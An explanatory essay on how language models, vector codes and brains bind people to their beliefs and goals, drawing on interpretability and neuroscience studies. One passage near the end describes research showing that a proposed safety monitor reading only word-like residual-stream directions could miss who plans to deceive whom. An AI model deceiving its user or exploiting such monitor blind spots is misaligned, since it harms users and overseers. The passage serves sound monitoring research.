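# How language models keep track of which entity holds which belief or goal

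## What does it take to keep track of who believes or wants what?

Binding means linking pieces of information that belong together, such as a person and what that person wants, while keeping each link separate from the others. Psychologists have studied it for decades in human vision and memory. More recently, researchers have looked for it in large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs write by predicting text one small piece at a time. Much of the text they process involves several people who want different things and hold different beliefs, some of them false.

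While Bob is outside on the phone, Ann orders tea from a café waiter. Bob comes back and orders two coffees, one for himself and one for Ann, who he says never drinks anything else. So Ann wants tea, Bob wants coffee, and Bob wrongly believes that Ann wants coffee. If the waiter noted only what came up (Ann, Bob, tea, coffee, wanting, believing), his list would also fit an exchange in which Ann wants coffee, Bob wants tea, and Ann is the one who is mistaken. He could tell from the list which drinks to make, but not who wants which.

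His list lacks pairings. A pairing is one link made by binding, such as the link between Ann and tea. A pairing that concerns a state of mind has three parts: a holder (Ann), an attitude (a belief, a goal or a commitment) and a content (tea). Developmental psychology has a close precedent. Leslie (2000), in *"Theory of Mind" as a Mechanism of Selective Attention*, proposed that a two-year-old who watches her mother talk to a banana represents an agent (mother), an attitude (pretending), the thing in the world that anchors the attitude (the banana) and a content ("it is a telephone"). Treating the anchor as part of the content gives the three parts used here.

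The usual textbook example of binding is a red square next to a blue circle. Two colours can be matched with two shapes in two ways, four with four in 24, and eight with eight in 40,320, but a viewer can match them by location because the red and the square are in the same place. The café example is harder because nothing about the name "Ann" suits it to tea, and a model cannot have learned the match in training. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the example of Alice, who lives in the capital of France, and Bob, who lives in the capital of Thailand. A model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, can supply the fact that the capital of France is Paris. But the fact that Alice lives there comes only from the passage, so the model has to build the pairing in its temporary internal activity as it reads.

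A belief about somebody else's goal is harder again, because its content is itself a pairing:

- wants(Ann, tea)
- wants(Bob, coffee)
- believes(Bob, wants(Ann, coffee))

Ann and coffee each appear twice, in different positions. A reader who drops the outer layer of the last line will conclude that Ann wants both drinks. The reader still needs the false pairing to answer questions about Bob, such as why he orders the wrong drink, but must not use it to answer what Ann wants. Ordinary language is full of such structure. The linguist Ray Jackendoff's example is "The little star's beside a big star". According to *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience*, even this sentence involves orders of magnitude more bindings than the coloured shapes.

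### The false-belief test

Psychologists use the false-belief test to find out whether someone can keep another person's belief separate from the facts. In its best-known form, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The right answer is the basket, and Leslie points out that it depends on both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief that it is in the basket. In the 1985 study that used this version, 85% of typically developing four-year-olds passed, as did 86% of children with Down syndrome and 20% of autistic children. The experimenters also asked where the marble was at the start and where it was now, to identify any children who had not followed the story.

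A companion task replaces Sally's belief with a photograph. A child photographs a toy cat on a chair, the experimenter moves the cat to a bed, and the child, who has not seen the print, says where the cat is in the picture. Three-year-olds typically fail this task too and four-year-olds typically pass, so the Sally story seems to depend partly on a general skill of keeping an outdated record separate from the present facts. But autistic children did almost perfectly on photographs while failing on beliefs, which Leslie takes as evidence for a separate mechanism for mental states. The same dispute now extends to language models, which pass the classic test. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traces their success partly to general machinery that detects a mismatch between a representation and the current state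 of the world, and leaves open whether belief-specific machinery also contributes.

The Sally-Anne story is a flawed test of binding because the usual wrong answer, the box, is both where the marble is and where Anne believes it is. That answer alone doesn't show whether the child ignored Sally's belief or attributed Anne's belief to her. Adding a third character who thinks the marble is in a drawer would help to distinguish these two errors.

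### Where a transformer could keep a pairing

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a separate list of numbers for each token position. That list, thousands of numbers long in a large model, is the residual stream at that position. The model passes it through dozens of layers, and each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, layer $\ell$ computes

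$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

The MLP term is a small network that processes each position separately. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each position produces a query (roughly, a description of the information relevant to it), a key (a description of the information it contains) and a value (the information it can pass on). The model scores a query against the keys, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, uses those weights to average the values, and adds the result to the list at the position that produced the query.

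In models that write from left to right, attention reaches only backwards. In "Ann wants tea", the model's representation at "Ann" can't include information from "tea", which comes later, so the model has to record the link between Ann and tea at "tea" or later.

A toy calculation shows why a model needs a link between a person and what they want. Suppose the question is "What does Ann want?" and the keys at "tea" and "coffee" both encode only "a drink that somebody wants". They match the query equally well, so each gets a weight of 0.5 and the model has no basis for choosing between them. If the key at "tea" also carries a mark of Ann that raises its score by 3, its weight becomes $e^3/(e^3+1)$, or about 0.95. The mark might be Ann's name or an abstract tag shared by Ann and the drink, which Feng and Steinhardt call a binding ID.

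### Reading the numbers and changing them

Researchers look for pairings with two main tools. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity. To build one for the café, write a few thousand short passages in which Ann wants tea and Bob coffee, or the other way round. Run the model on each, save the numbers at the final full stop, and train the classifier on most of them to output Ann's drink. If it does well on the passages it has not seen, Ann's drink is there to be read. (Half the passages should mention Bob first. Otherwise the classifier could succeed by picking up which drink came last, with no pairing involved.)

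A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues list several reasons for doubt: later layers may not use the information, the probe may have learned to detect something merely correlated with it, and a powerful enough probe may compute the answer itself.

To test whether a model uses information in its internal activity, researchers change that activity and observe the output. In an interchange intervention, also called patching, they replace part of the activity from one input with activity from another. For example, they could run a model on "Ann wants tea. Bob wants coffee." and again on "Ann wants juice. Bob wants milk." They would then copy the activity at "juice" over the activity at "tea" in the first run, leave the rest of the passage unchanged, and ask what each person wants. If the model now answers juice for Ann and still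 answers coffee for Bob, it was getting Ann's drink from that position. Feng and Steinhardt did this with people and countries in LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. The model gave the new country for the right person, and its answer for the other person did not change.

Probing and patching can disagree. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave the open model Qwen3-32B lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Their probes could read a character's trait from the next character's tokens, such as Alice's tallness from Bob's. But when they patched Bob's tokens and asked whether anyone in the list was tall, the answer barely changed, whereas patching Alice's own tokens changed it. The model did use the information on Bob's tokens to answer a different question, who came after Alice. So whether a model uses information depends on the question. A patch that has no effect is also weaker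 evidence than one that does, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

### Four failures that look alike

If a model reads the café exchange and then gives a wrong answer about who wants or believes what, at least four things could have gone wrong.

| Failure | In the café | Pattern in the answers | Evidence from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pairing is lost | Nothing links Ann to either drink | Guesses, spread over the drinks on offer | Probes find Ann's drink nowhere |
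| The pairing is swapped | Ann goes with coffee, Bob with tea | Other people's items, more often than guessing would give, and from predictable people | Probes read the wrong pairing |
| The pairing is intact but not used | Ann goes with tea, but the answer comes from elsewhere | Wrong on one question, right on another that needs the same pairing | Probes read the right pairing on failed trials |
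| The model infers the wrong belief or goal | Both orders are right, but the model concludes that Bob knows Ann's | Right about events, wrong about minds | The error survives when the model gets a correct record of events |

Lost and swapped pairings are the easiest to confuse, because a model that has lost a pairing and guesses will often name someone else's item. With two drinks, a pure guess gives Ann Bob's coffee half the time. With eight people and eight drinks, seven out of eight guesses would look like swaps. Checking whose item the model gave is more informative. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven models that answer questions about images, using photographs of several cars, cups or people in a row. The five open models gave an answer belonging to another item in the row on about 20% of all questions, and the two commercial ones on about 8%. About 81%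 of these swaps came from an immediate neighbour. Most of the benchmark's rows had only three items, so a source picked at random would be a neighbour about 60% of the time. The excess is still substantial, and hard to explain by pure guessing.

Asking about everybody also helps distinguish a swap from a lost pairing. If the model has swapped two pairings, Ann gets coffee and Bob gets tea; if it has lost Ann's and used Bob's instead, both get coffee. Tabi, Husain and Manohar (2026), in *Evidence from multifeature whole-report in visual short-term memory*, designed a human memory experiment around this distinction, asking participants to reproduce the colour and place of all three dots they had seen instead of just one. Even a clear swap can occur when memory has stored the right pairings. McMaster, Tomić and colleagues (2022), in *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by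 cue-feature variability*, found that people swap more when they remember the cue less precisely, which suggests that the mistake happens when they look up the answer. For a language model, that would mean the pairings are correct but the question is matched to the wrong one, which is close to the case of a pairing that is intact but not used.

The best direct evidence for unused pairings comes from Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*. They gave sixteen fairly small open models eight arbitrary pairings of a noun with an action word, then 64 random tokens as a distraction, and asked for the action that went with one noun. In the fourteen models that made enough mistakes to study, a probe recovered the right action on about 32% of the failed trials on average, against 12.5% for picking an action at random. When they changed only the noun in the question, the probe's reading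 generally changed too, so the probe was not just picking up a recent word. They then pushed the activity of eight models towards whatever the probe had read, without using the right answer, and accuracy rose in all eight, by 17 percentage points on average.

So the pairing was still recoverable for some wrong answers. The probe missed it in about two thirds of the failures, but a miss doesn't prove that the pairing was gone. The repair pushed the model's activity toward a particular answer word, so it shows that the probe's reading was often correct and that activity at that point can sway the output, but not that the model normally retrieves the answer that way.

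Unlike the other three, wrong inference can occur even when every stated pairing is correct. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tried to isolate it by having a language model translate each story into a formal planning language and using an ordinary program to track who was where and saw what. With that record, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, went from 61% to 88% on a set of questions about what people in a household believe and want. Most of its errors there had apparently come from misreading or losing track of events. The team then inspected 40 of the remaining failures on this test and a similar one. The record was faulty in 13. In the other 27, the record was correct but the model drew the wrong conclusion. For example, when Karen opened a microwave, saw chips and left them there, the model inferred that she was looking for chips.

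A simpler check pairs each question about a belief with one about the facts. The multilingual benchmark *XToM* (2025) treats a right factual answer with a wrong belief answer as a failure of reasoning about minds, and two wrong answers as a failure to understand the text. But the first pattern could also come from a model that had swapped two characters' beliefs.

Correct answers can also be misleading. A model that only links Bob with coffee would correctly answer "coffee" when asked what Bob thinks Ann wants, but it would give the same answer if Bob had ordered Ann a juice.

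## How can one list of numbers hold several pairings without mixing them?

At the full stop that ends the café exchange, a model may need one list of numbers, or vector, to hold both Ann's order and Bob's. The simplest way to combine several vectors is to add them. Suppose each word has a vector of just two numbers:

- Ann = (1, 0)
- Bob = (0, 1)
- tea = (3, 1)
- coffee = (2, 2)

The four vectors add up to (6, 4) whether Ann wants tea and Bob wants coffee or the other way round. Longer vectors would not help, because addition ignores how the items were grouped. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) gives the same example with shapes, where "red circle" plus "blue triangle" equals "red triangle" plus "blue circle".

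One fix is to give every combination its own vector, so that "Ann-with-tea" is unrelated to "Ann-with-coffee". The two totals would then differ. But a thousand people and a thousand drinks would need a million vectors, and nothing learned about Ann-with-tea would carry over to Bob-with-tea. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, consider this scheme hopeless for natural language, where almost any noun can be the subject or object of almost any verb.

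### Multiplying before adding

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, showed how to build the combinations from reusable parts. He began the work as a response to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks cannot properly represent structured thoughts. His method describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the café, the roles can be "Ann's order" and "Bob's order", with the two people's vectors standing for them, and the fillers are the drinks. Multiply every number in a filler by every number in its role and arrange the results in a grid. This is the tensor product, written ⊗. Then add the grids:

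$$M=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i$$

If Ann wants tea and Bob wants coffee, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

If Ann wants coffee and Bob wants tea, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

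The two assignments now give different grids, each of which is still a list of four numbers, read row by row. To find out what Ann wants, we multiply the grid by her vector. For each row, we multiply each number by the matching number in her vector and add the results. The first grid gives (3, 1), which is tea, and the second gives (2, 2), which is coffee. Smolensky calls this step unbinding.

With these role vectors the method looks almost too easy, since Ann's drink simply sits in the first column and Bob's in the second. When each role vector is a single 1 among zeros, as *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) points out, a tensor product is nothing more than a row of separate slots. But the method does not need slots. Let Ann be (0.6, 0.8) and Bob (0.8, −0.6). With tea for Ann and coffee for Bob, the grid becomes

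$$\begin{pmatrix}3.4&1.2\\2.2&-0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Neither column is a drink, and every number depends on both orders. But multiplying by Ann's vector still gives 3.4 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 3 and 2.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 1, which is tea. A network that stored pairings this way would have no single place that holds Ann's drink, even though the pairing can still be recovered.

### What happens when roles overlap

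In both examples so far, Ann's and Bob's vectors have a dot product of zero. (The dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, so it measures overlap.) Now put Ann back at (1, 0) and let Bob be (0.5, 1), which makes the dot product 0.5. With tea for Ann and coffee for Bob, the grid is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

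Multiplying by Ann's vector gives (4, 2), which is tea plus half of coffee. This leakage is crosstalk. With the orders swapped, the grid is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.5&3\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3.5&3\\2.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the answer for Ann is (3.5, 2.5), or coffee plus half of tea. In general, the share of Bob's drink that leaks into Ann's answer is their dot product divided by Ann's dot product with herself. If the two vectors have the same length, that is the cosine of the angle between them.

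A half share does not produce a wrong answer, because (4, 2) is still closer to tea than to coffee. But leaks from several guests add up. If three other guests all wanted coffee and each overlapped with Ann by 0.5, her answer would contain 1.5 parts coffee to one part tea, and the model would probably give her the wrong drink even though it had stored her order correctly.

There is a way to avoid the leak. Instead of Ann's own vector, use a vector whose dot product is 1 with Ann and 0 with Bob. This is Ann's dual vector, and here it is (1, −0.5). Multiplying the first overlapping grid by it gives (4 − 1, 2 − 1) = (3, 1), pure tea. Bob's dual vector is (0, 1), which gives (2, 2), pure coffee. In symbols, with $u_i$ as the dual of role $r_i$,

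$$Mu_i=\sum_j f_j\,(r_j\cdot u_i)=f_i$$

Smolensky proved that recovery is exact whenever each role has one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors can therefore overlap and still allow exact recovery. But vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so if a third guest, Carl, were added, at least one guest's order could no longer be recovered exactly. A network also has to compute the duals, and each dual depends on the whole set of roles. Even if the vectors are long enough to add Carl, Ann's dual may have to change although her order has not.

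If a network has more roles than its vectors have room for, accuracy declines gradually. Smolensky calculated the decline for role vectors pointing in random directions. The typical overlap between such vectors shrinks with the square root of their length, so holding ten times as many pairings takes vectors a hundred times as long. By his formula, the expected leakage is as large as the right answer at about 13 pairings for role vectors of 100 numbers, and at about 126 for vectors of 10,000. He considered the estimate very conservative, because it adds up the sizes of the leaks although many would cancel out.

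### From drinks to beliefs about drinks

Tensor products mix up pairings if the roles are too general. Suppose the roles were "the one who wants" and "the thing wanted". Ann and Bob would both fill the first role, tea and coffee would both fill the second, and the sum would again be the same whichever person wanted tea. Smolensky gives an example with letters, in which the pairs *ab* and *cd* have the same sum as *ad* and *cb*. The earlier examples avoided this problem by making each person the role for their own drink.

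His method also allows more than two factors, so a pairing about a state of mind can take one factor each for the holder, the attitude and the content:

$$\text{Ann}\otimes\text{wants}\otimes\text{tea}\;+\;\text{Bob}\otimes\text{wants}\otimes\text{coffee}$$

Each product is now a cube of numbers instead of a grid. Unbinding with the duals of Ann and "wants" leaves tea. Without the attitude as a factor, what a person wants would blend with what the same person believes.

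Bob's false belief about Ann's order takes five factors, since its content is itself a pairing:

$$\text{Bob}\otimes\text{believes}\otimes(\text{Ann}\otimes\text{wants}\otimes\text{coffee})$$

You have to supply Bob and "believes" as well as Ann and "wants" to get coffee from this product. If you supply only Ann and "wants", you get tea from the earlier sum.

The difficulty is size. If every item has a vector of 100 numbers, each extra factor multiplies the total by 100.

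| What the product holds | Factors | Numbers in a tensor product | Numbers in a holographic code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Ann with tea | 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Ann wants tea | 3 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Bob believes that Ann wants coffee | 5 | 10,000,000,000 | 100 |

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) examined seven language models that keep between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers per token, too few even for the second row. Shorter factors would help, but even with ten numbers each, the five-factor belief would need 100,000. The belief and the plain fact also have different sizes, so a network can't simply add them.

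### Keeping the size fixed

Plate set out to solve the size problem, and he names "think" and "believe" among the words that make nesting necessary. His holographic reduced representations replace the tensor product with circular convolution, written ⊛, which combines two vectors of $n$ numbers into one of the same length:

$$(c\circledast x)_j=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}c_k\,x_{j-k}$$

Subscripts that run off one end wrap round to the other. For three-number vectors such as Ann = (1, 2, 0) and tea = (3, 0, 1), the tensor product would have nine entries. Convolution sorts those nine into three groups along the grid's diagonals and adds up each group:

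$$(1\cdot3+2\cdot1+0\cdot0,\;\;1\cdot0+2\cdot3+0\cdot1,\;\;1\cdot1+2\cdot0+0\cdot3)=(5,\,6,\,1)$$

So the holographic code is a compressed tensor product. The compression loses information, so retrieval is only approximate. To retrieve tea, one combines the stored vector with Ann's using a companion operation, circular correlation. This works when the vectors are long, typically hundreds or thousands of random numbers centred on zero. Plate's formulas imply that the noise is about as strong as the signal even when the stored vector holds just one pair. The retrieved vector would then have a cosine of roughly 0.7 with the true one, or roughly 0.5 with three pairs stored.

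The right item is still easy to recognise if the retrieved vector can be compared with a list of candidates, because an unrelated random vector of 512 numbers would typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 with the true one. Plate therefore adds a clean-up memory, which stores every item the system might need to produce and returns the closest match. He estimates that one vector of 512 numbers can comfortably hold three pairs when there are 1,024 possible items.

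Because a pairing is now the same size as a single item, it can fill a role in a larger structure. Bob's belief becomes

$$\text{believe}+\text{believer}\circledast\text{Bob}+\text{believed}\circledast(\text{want}+\text{wanter}\circledast\text{Ann}+\text{wanted}\circledast\text{coffee})$$

A system can retrieve "coffee" in two ways. It can undo "believed" and "wanted" in a single step, which is quick but noisy. Or it can extract the whole inner pairing, clean it up, and then extract "coffee" from it. The second way is more accurate, but the system must already have stored the inner pairing, Bob's mistake, in its clean-up memory.

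Two old problems can return in this code. If a system adds "Ann wants tea" and "Bob wants coffee" as separate bundles with the same "wanter" and "wanted" roles, the total is the same as if Ann wanted coffee and Bob wanted tea. Plate fixes this by convolving each bundle with a distinct vector before adding. Circular convolution also gives the same result in either order, so when the cause and effect in a causal claim are themselves causal claims, the cause of the effect has the same address as the effect of the cause. This second problem doesn't arise for beliefs held by people, because a believer is not a structure with roles of its own, and Plate mentions variants of the operation that do respect order.

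The choice between the codes depends on how deeply the pairings are nested. For a few flat pairings with short role vectors, tensor products are exact and small enough to use. Nested beliefs quickly make them too large, and a system then needs the other code, which is noisy and requires a second memory. Adding the same tag to a person and a drink, as in Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs, takes fewer resources than either code, but it works only if the two items have separate vectors to carry the tag.

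### Do trained networks use such codes?

Nobody builds tensor products into an ordinary language model, so any such code would have to emerge in training. The main way to look for one is by imitation. Researchers write down which fillers and roles they think an input contains, then fit a formula that turns those into vectors as close as possible to the network's own:

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

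The fitting procedure chooses the filler vectors, the role vectors, and the numbers in $W$ and $b$, which compress and reshape the grid. Researchers then replace the network's own vectors with the formula's and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right output.

*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) introduced the method for recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. It also tested other ways of binding on a network that reverses lists of digits, and here too compression made the results worse. With 20 numbers per vector, the tensor product worked well but circular convolution, which compresses it, did not. With 60, convolution could imitate the network using one suitable set of roles but not another.

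McCoy and colleagues later repeated the reversal test with letters. Their formula preserved at least 99.98% of the outputs of ten recurrent networks when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. It did poorly when positions were counted only from the left, or when every letter had the same role, which amounts to plain addition. As a control, they trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a task for which the original order is irrelevant. Plain addition approximated these networks well. Apparently networks keep the pairings that their task requires and can drop the rest.

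For the seven language models, the team examined the vector at the full stop after sentences such as "The spy helped the poet." A formula with the roles subject, verb and object captured everything needed to reconstruct the sentence. But a separate network trained for this task did the reconstruction, so the test could not show that the language models use the code themselves.

A larger experiment with GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, addressed that. The team replaced the model's vectors for each whole problem, at every layer, with vectors built from formulas, and let the model write its answer from these. Over six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar, its accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points. The best formula gave each token's vector many role-filler pairs, for that token and everything before it. Formulas that allowed each token only its own pair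 did worse. At least in these tasks, one list of numbers does seem to hold several pairings.

The strongest evidence comes from edits. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" describing the object and added its vector for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS then usually continued the text as if the economists were the polite ones. Edits that moved an adjective from one noun to the other succeeded 98% of the time, and the average across 31 kinds of edit was about 90%. When an edit swapped one item for another, changing only that item's own token worked almost as well as changing every token. When an edit moved an item to a new role, success dropped substantially unless the researchers also changed later tokens. This suggests that GPT-OSS stores an item's identity mostly at the item's own token and spreads information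 about its role across the tokens that follow.

McCoy and colleagues also left some combinations out when fitting the formula, such as those with a certain noun as the subject. Except for arithmetic in GPT-OSS, the formula still predicted the network's vectors for most of the missing combinations. It could not have done so if each combination had its own unrelated vector.

Circular convolution and the other main codes of this family are all special cases of the fitted formula, so a good fit does not show which of them a network uses. It also does not show that the network multiplies anything, because the formula describes the finished vectors and not how the network makes them. The researchers supplied the roles themselves, in tidy problems where it was fairly clear what the roles should be. None of the tasks was about what people believe or want.

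How much of a vector the formula explains also varies. Zhang and McCoy fitted it to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." In three models built to turn sentences into vectors, it explained over 90% of the variation in the numbers. For three language models, they report only that it explained over 60%, so it may miss almost 40%. They also showed that probes can succeed on such vectors because reading off the subject of a sentence does the same job as unbinding the subject role. Probes they calculated directly from the formula performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way.

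Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for the same structure in a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states (empty, current player's piece or opponent's piece), so an ordinary probe needs 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and state. The researchers' probe instead combined a vector of 52 numbers for each square with a vector of two numbers for each state. It read the board with 99% accuracy using little more than half as many adjustable numbers as an ordinary probe. A version with separate vectors for row, column and state worked as well.

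When researchers changed a square's state inside the model by swapping one product for another, the model's predicted legal moves changed to match, with almost no errors. But edits made with ordinary probes worked equally well, so the edits alone are not a reason to prefer the tensor product. The better argument is that the model's 192 directions have so much in common that a much smaller set of parts can generate them. The grid here has only 52 × 2 = 104 numbers, which fit easily into the model's 512.

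Even if a model's full vector keeps roles apart, a partial reading of it may not. One proposed safety monitor reads only the part of the residual stream that corresponds most directly to words, to show people which concepts are active in a model before it answers. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, point out that a plan by the model to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a plan by the user to deceive the model. They tested three open models on sentences about who did what to whom. Probes on the full residual stream identified each person's role almost perfectly, but probes on the word-like part were close to chance. Such a monitor could therefore report *model*, *user*, *plan* and *deceive* without revealing who was deceiving whom. The word-like part may still matter for binding in some models, since deleting its ten most active directions damaged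 binding in one of the three, Gemma-3-27B-IT.

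## How might brains keep pairings apart?

Neurons that each respond to one colour or shape have the same problem as added vectors. A red square next to a blue circle activates the same neurons as a blue square next to a red circle. The brain can't solve this by reserving a neuron for each combination, because there are far too many. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg complained that conventional theory could not express a relation between active cells, such as that they represent parts of the same object.

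Von der Malsburg proposed that the brain marks pairings by when neurons fire, an idea called binding by synchrony. A neuron signals how well a stimulus suits it by how often it fires, so the exact timing of its firing could carry other information. The neurons for red and square would fire within a few milliseconds of each other, and those for blue and circle would fire together at a different moment. Von der Malsburg also supposed that connections between neurons switch on and off quickly, depending on which neurons have been firing together.

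The best-known evidence came from cats. Gray and Singer (1989), in *Stimulus-specific neuronal oscillations in orientation columns of cat visual cortex*, moved bars of light across the part of the visual field that a group of neurons covered. When the bar was the kind those neurons responded to, their firing rose and fell about 40 times a second, in step with the electrical rhythm of the surrounding tissue. The thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, showed no such rhythm, so the cortex apparently produced it.

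The same group then compared firing at two places about 7 mm apart. According to *Synchrony Unbound*, a critical review by Shadlen and Movshon (1999), the correlation was strongest when one long bar covered both places, weaker with two similar but separate bars, and weakest when two bars moved in opposite directions. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if synchrony marks the parts of one object.

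### Reasoning with firing times

Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning*, applied the idea to facts and rules. Their model has a node for each person or thing, and a node for each role in a relation, such as giver, recipient and gift. Given "John gave Mary a book", it can infer that Mary owns the book:

1. John's node fires together with the giver node, then Mary's with the recipient node, then the book's with the gift node. The sequence repeats every cycle.
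2. The wiring contains the rule that people own what they receive as gifts. One link runs from recipient to owner and another from gift to thing owned.
3. A role node fires at the same point in the cycle as the node that drives it. The owner node therefore starts to fire with Mary, and the thing-owned node with the book.

Because the links connect roles rather than people, they work for any recipient and any gift. To answer a question like "Does Mary own the book?", the model spreads activity backwards from owner to recipient and checks whether the timing matches a stored fact. It can apply all relevant rules at once, so the time it needs depends on the length of the chain of reasoning, not on the number of stored rules.

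In the café example from the first section, Ann and Bob both fill the role of the one who wants, so that node would fire once with Ann and once with Bob, while the node for the thing wanted would fire once with tea and once with coffee. Nothing would link Ann's firing to tea's, so the pattern wouldn't show who wants which drink. Adding up role-filler pairs creates the same ambiguity when the roles are too general. One remedy is to give the relation several copies of its roles, one for each order, but the number of copies then limits how many orders can be represented at once.

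*Distributed Representations of Structure* (Hummel and Holyoak, 1997) describes LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), a model that uses synchrony to find analogies. LISA represents each person and each role as a pattern of activity over many shared units that stand for bits of meaning, such as *human* or *provides*. Suppose LISA compares "Ann feeds the cat" with "Carl serves Bob". Ann and the feeder role fire together, and their activity spreads to the second sentence. Carl and Bob are both human, but only Carl's role also involves providing something, so Carl responds more strongly. LISA then strengthens a temporary link between units that were active together, here Ann and Carl. The cat and the role of being fed fire at the next moment, and they activate Bob and his role. If everything fired at once, nothing would favour Carl over Bob as the match for Ann.

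A whole proposition can also fill a role in LISA. "Bob believes that Ann wants coffee" therefore takes four pairs: Bob with believer, the inner proposition with the thing believed, Ann with wanter, and coffee with the thing wanted.

### How many pairings fit into a cycle?

If one cycle lasts $T$ milliseconds and neurons count as synchronous when they fire within a window of $w$ milliseconds, the number of separate moments is at most

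$$N\approx\frac{T}{w}$$

These rhythms run at 30 to 80 cycles a second, according to *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023). Shadlen and Movshon assume a precision of 5 to 10 milliseconds, and note that von der Malsburg originally thought it would need to be about 3 milliseconds.

| Cycles per second | Length of cycle | Moments with a 3 ms window | With 5 ms | With 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
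| 30 | 33 ms | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| 40 | 25 ms | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 80 | 12.5 ms | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A scheme like LISA's gives each role-filler pair its own moment, so the two café orders need four moments and Bob's false belief needs another four. All eight would fit only with the narrowest window and a fairly slow rhythm. With five moments, the brain would have to switch between pairs, keeping some in a longer-lasting form of memory while it worked on the others. Shastri and Ajjanagadde's scheme can use fewer moments, because a person or thing keeps the same moment however many roles it fills.

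### Does the brain use synchrony this way?

Shadlen and Movshon's most basic objection is that synchrony would only label the parts of an object after another process had determined which parts belong together. They also ask what would read the label. A neuron that responds only when a particular group of inputs fires together is, in effect, reserved for that combination, and the theory was meant to avoid the need for such neurons.

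The label may be impossible to read in any case. If a neuron had ten inputs, each firing at random 10 times a second, four spikes would arrive within 5 milliseconds by chance only about once a second, so such a cluster would stand out. But cortical neurons have thousands of inputs and receive several hundred excitatory spikes for each one they send. A neuron that received 300 spikes for each one it sent, and fired 50 times a second, would receive about 75 in any 5 milliseconds, so every spike would be synchronous with dozens of others.

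The recordings were also weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Shadlen and Movshon count only two published cases of the three-way comparison over 7 mm. The long bar also stimulated the neurons between the two sites, which could have synchronized them without any role for binding. Some laboratories found the rhythm at about half their recording sites, but most found it at only 2–5%.

Defenders of synchrony have answered some of these objections. The early recordings came from anaesthetised cats, but Gray and Prisco (1997) found the rhythm in alert cats too. In a later review, Singer responds to the complaint that synchrony comes and goes too readily to be useful. He argues that this volatility has advantages and that synchrony has several other functions, such as selecting and routing signals.

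Direct tests, however, have mostly gone against the theory. In one that Roelfsema describes, monkeys had to mentally trace one of two curves to find the circle at its end. Neurons in the primary visual cortex were no more synchronised when they responded to the same curve than to different ones, and in one monkey they did not synchronise at all. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) reports a similar result for spikes in an area that processes motion. Local electrical rhythms there were sometimes more synchronised when features belonged together, but the change was small compared with the variation between recording sites.

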